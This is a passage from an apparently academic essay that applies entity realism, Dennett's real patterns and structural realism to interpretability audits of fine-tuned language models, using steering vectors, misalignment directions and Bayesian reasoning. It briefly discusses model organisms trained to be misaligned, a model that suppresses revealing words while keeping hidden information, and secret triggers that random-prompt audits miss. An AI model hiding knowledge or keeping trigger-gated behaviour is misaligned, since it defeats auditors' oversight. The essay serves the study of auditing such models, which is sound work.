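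Khalili (2023), in *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism*, notes that Hacking's clearest cases are entities that scientists use as tools to investigate something else. Preventative steering is similar in that it uses a persona vector to influence training. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from misalignment during training strengthened it, while random vectors did not. This is good evidence that the direction corresponds to something that training acts on, though it doesn't establish what that something is.

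Matthias Egg, a more recent entity realist, sets stricter conditions. A hypothesis must attribute a property to a concrete thing, and it must be clear what modifying that property would mean. Its observable consequences must be true, and it must have no serious rival that explains the same evidence. Egg's example is beta decay, a form of radioactivity in which energy seemed to disappear. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an undetected particle carried the energy away, while Niels Bohr proposed that energy is conserved only statistically. Only Pauli's hypothesis specified a cause that one could in principle modify.

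The expression h + αv specifies exactly how a difference vector v modifies the activation h. The difficulty is that many other vectors can steer just as well. An entity realist could respond by believing only in what these equivalent vectors have in common, which is their effect Jv on the outputs.

Markus Eronen proposes a different test of whether something is real, based on whether scientists can detect it in several independent ways. Unrelated methods would be unlikely to agree on something that did not exist. Whale words appeared in the weights, activations and outputs of the whale models, but these readings are only partly independent because they all rank the same vocabulary. Comparing vectors directly gives less agreement. A rank-one adapter that made a model misaligned wrote along a direction almost unrelated to the misalignment direction in the activations. Together, the evidence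 is stronger for the claim that fine-tuning changed something connected with whales or misalignment than for the claim that one particular direction is real.

Critics of entity realism object that scientists need theories to manipulate unseen things, so believing in the things requires believing the theories. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can steer a model with access to its activations and some linear algebra. They need a theory of features only to explain why steering works.

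### Transfer between fine-tunes

Joshi and colleagues count transfer to new conditions as evidence that a steering vector corresponds to a stable internal variable. They also look for effects confined to a specific part of the activation space and, ideally, interventions that combine as expected with the model's other computations. The transfer of misalignment directions between fine-tuned models therefore seems to support realism, but the strength of that support depends on the type of intervention.

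Fine-tunes of one base model usually have very similar later layers. Adding αv to the activations, where v is a direction and α its scale, changes the output scores by about αJ₁v in one fine-tune and αJ₂v in another, where J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of the scores with respect to those activations. If J₁ and J₂ are nearly equal, the effects will be similar whether or not either model normally uses v. Reproducing the effect in a second fine-tune then shows little more than that the two models share a base model.

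Removing a direction is a more demanding test because it has an effect only if the second model's activations have a component along that direction. Soligo and colleagues eliminated most of the misalignment in two other models by removing transferred directions. Their result supports the view that several fine-tunes use something the base model already had.

In Li and colleagues' Olmo models, directions did not transfer between medical advice and insecure code, and they had little effect in a model that shared only pretraining with them. An entity realist could reasonably believe in a direction common to advice-trained fine-tunes of one model. The results do not support a general misalignment feature, which would require transfer between different training formats and between models with separate origins.

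### Patterns and structure

Daniel Dennett proposed a position between realism and instrumentalism in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". A pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains some errors. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and both can be real.

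A mean difference is a brief description in this sense, because it replaces thousands of activation differences with one vector. The share of the total squared difference that it captures is

R = ‖δ̄‖² / E‖δ‖².

If the activations shift by the same vector on every text, R = 1. If they shift by (2, 1) on half the texts and by (0, 1) on the rest, the mean shift is (1, 1), with a squared length of 2. The average squared length of the individual shifts is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so R = 2/3. If the shifts cancel, the mean is zero and R = 0, even though every activation changed.

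We can describe the (2, 1) and (0, 1) example exactly with two vectors and one yes-or-no label per text. Describing it as (0, 1) everywhere plus (2, 0) on half the texts takes just as much information. On Dennett's view, if the two descriptions also predict equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is correct, but a realist about features would insist that there is.

A useful pattern should predict new cases as well as give a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but they doubt that a zip file gives anyone more understanding than the original. Different patterns may predict different things. The misalignment direction predicts what steering will do, while another direction that Li and colleagues fitted was better at predicting how harmful a model's answers would be. Someone who believes in real patterns can accept both. But the tone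 and headings of the training documents also easily meet this standard, so finding a real pattern does not mean that an auditor has found the behaviour that matters.

Structural realists believe in the relations that a theory describes, but not in its account of the things related. John Worrall revived the position in 1989 with an example from optics. Augustin Fresnel believed light was a vibration in a mechanical ether, and derived equations for how it reflects and refracts. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the equations. Joshi and colleagues trace the idea to Henri Poincaré and apply it to representation learning. Mathematical results in that field typically recover a family of equivalent descriptions instead of one true set of hidden variables. Researchers learn only what those descriptions have in common, like the geometry that Cartesian and polar coordinates both describe.

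In model diffing, the structure would be whatever stays the same when the coordinates change. If we rotate the residual stream of both models by the same matrix Q and adjust the weights to match, each difference δ becomes Qδ. Its coordinates change, but its length, its angles with other differences and its effect on the outputs stay the same. A structural realist could therefore believe that two fine-tunes changed a model in similar ways without believing that either change is a feature.

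Steering vectors are harder to compare, because even nearly orthogonal ones can have similar effects, as in the experiments on chain-of-thought faithfulness. For such vectors, the cosine between Jv₁ and Jv₂, unlike the cosine between v₁ and v₂, would show how similar their effects on the output scores are. A structural realist has to decide which of these relations counts as the structure.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's structuralism in 1928. The bare claim that relations with a certain structure exist is true of almost any collection with enough members. Researchers can avoid this problem in claims about networks by naming the relation, such as a vector's effect on the output scores.

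### The no-miracles argument

The best-known argument for scientific realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue by the same reasoning that a network that makes accurate predictions about new cases probably contains representations of things in the world, and that an explanation that accurately predicts a network's internal activity probably describes how the network works. They conclude that researchers should be realists about features, understood as variables in a network's computation.

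Model organisms reveal a gap in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument about networks. They reason that training data inherits its structure from the world, so a network that captures the data captures something about the world. The cake organism learned to predict documents that recommend frozen butter, which shows that it captured something about those documents but not that it learned the truth about baking.

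*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues for the weaker conclusion that predictive success supports only hidden "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were also about something. The paper presents this conclusion as compatible with both anti-realism and selective realism, the belief in only some parts of successful theories. If a cat shift helps explain the model's output, one could regard it as a quasi-representation without claiming that it is about cats.

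The argument about explanations is more relevant to auditing. A researcher might argue that lens readings could not have pointed to the right subject for most narrow organisms, short of a miracle, unless fine-tuning had added the corresponding features. This argument is undermined by Diff Mining and perplexity differencing, which often find the subject too, using only model outputs and no hypothesis about the model's internals. Fine-tuning may simply have made certain words more likely across ordinary text, which would explain why all these methods succeed.

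Let T be the claim that fine-tuning added the feature, and S the success of the reading. By Bayes' theorem,

P(T | S) = P(S | T) P(T) / [P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T)].

Suppose T has a probability of 0.3 before the reading, and the reading would succeed 90 per cent of the time if T were true. If it would succeed only 10 per cent of the time if T were false, a success raises the probability of T to 0.79. But if broad changes in the outputs would make the reading succeed 80 per cent of the time without the feature, a success raises the probability only to 0.33.

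The formula also shows why the starting probability matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument ignored this probability, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Auditors could make a related mistake by counting only a method's striking successes and ignoring the models on which it failed, such as most of those with a behaviour built into post-training.

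Output-only methods do not undermine Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own version, which requires an explanation to predict the activations at each layer as well as the outputs, and requires those activations to meet Harding's criteria. Naming the subject of the training does not meet this standard. A more suitable explanation would be that fine-tuning adds αv at layer ℓ and leaves the later layers unchanged. This implies a specific activation difference at every later layer for each new text, which researchers could check without a lens. The steering vectors that worked in Shih and colleagues' language tasks would do badly as explanations of this kind because they were dozens of times longer than the natural changes they were meant to reproduce.

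Some results are harder to explain as changes in ordinary outputs. In the whale model trained to suppress revealing words, a whale word stayed at the top of the weight reading but fell far down the output comparison. The weights evidently contained information about whales that those outputs did not show. This supports realism about the information, but it doesn't show that the model stores it as a single whale feature.

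### What each position permits

The table shows what an auditor with suitable evidence could say under each position. "Feature realism" is the view that a model has a definite set of features, which researchers could in principle list.

| Position | These models differ | This vector changes behaviour | The fine-tuned model represents X | Nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive empiricism | Yes | Yes | Possibly true, but belief is unnecessary | At most, no other observable change |
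| Pragmatism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if saying so helps prediction or control | At most, nothing else that matters for the purpose |
| Feature realism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the vector meets criteria such as Harding's | Only with a complete list of features |
| Entity realism | Yes | Yes | Something real is there, but its content needs further evidence | No |
| Real patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the description is compact and predictive | No, since other patterns may remain |
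| Structural realism | Yes | Yes | Only as a claim about relations | At most, no other change in the chosen relations |

Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight, so the claim that "nothing else changed" is almost always false if taken literally. An auditor who makes it presumably means that nothing else important changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and they add that how to measure precision is also a choice. An auditor would need to state the scale and the measure before anyone could judge whether the claim is true.

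Even a claim about behaviour alone is hard to support. If an unwanted behaviour never appears in 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it appears in less than about 0.3 per cent of similar prompts, because 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. This result gives no assurance about other kinds of prompts, such as those with a secret trigger. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

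An auditor who thinks that one vector accounts for the whole change could test this by adding only that part of the activation difference to the base model:

h̃ = h_base + Pδ,

where P projects onto the vector. If the base model then behaves like the fine-tuned model, the other changes have little effect on the texts tested. A single clear difference in behaviour would show that something else had changed, whereas any number of matching answers would leave untested prompts open.
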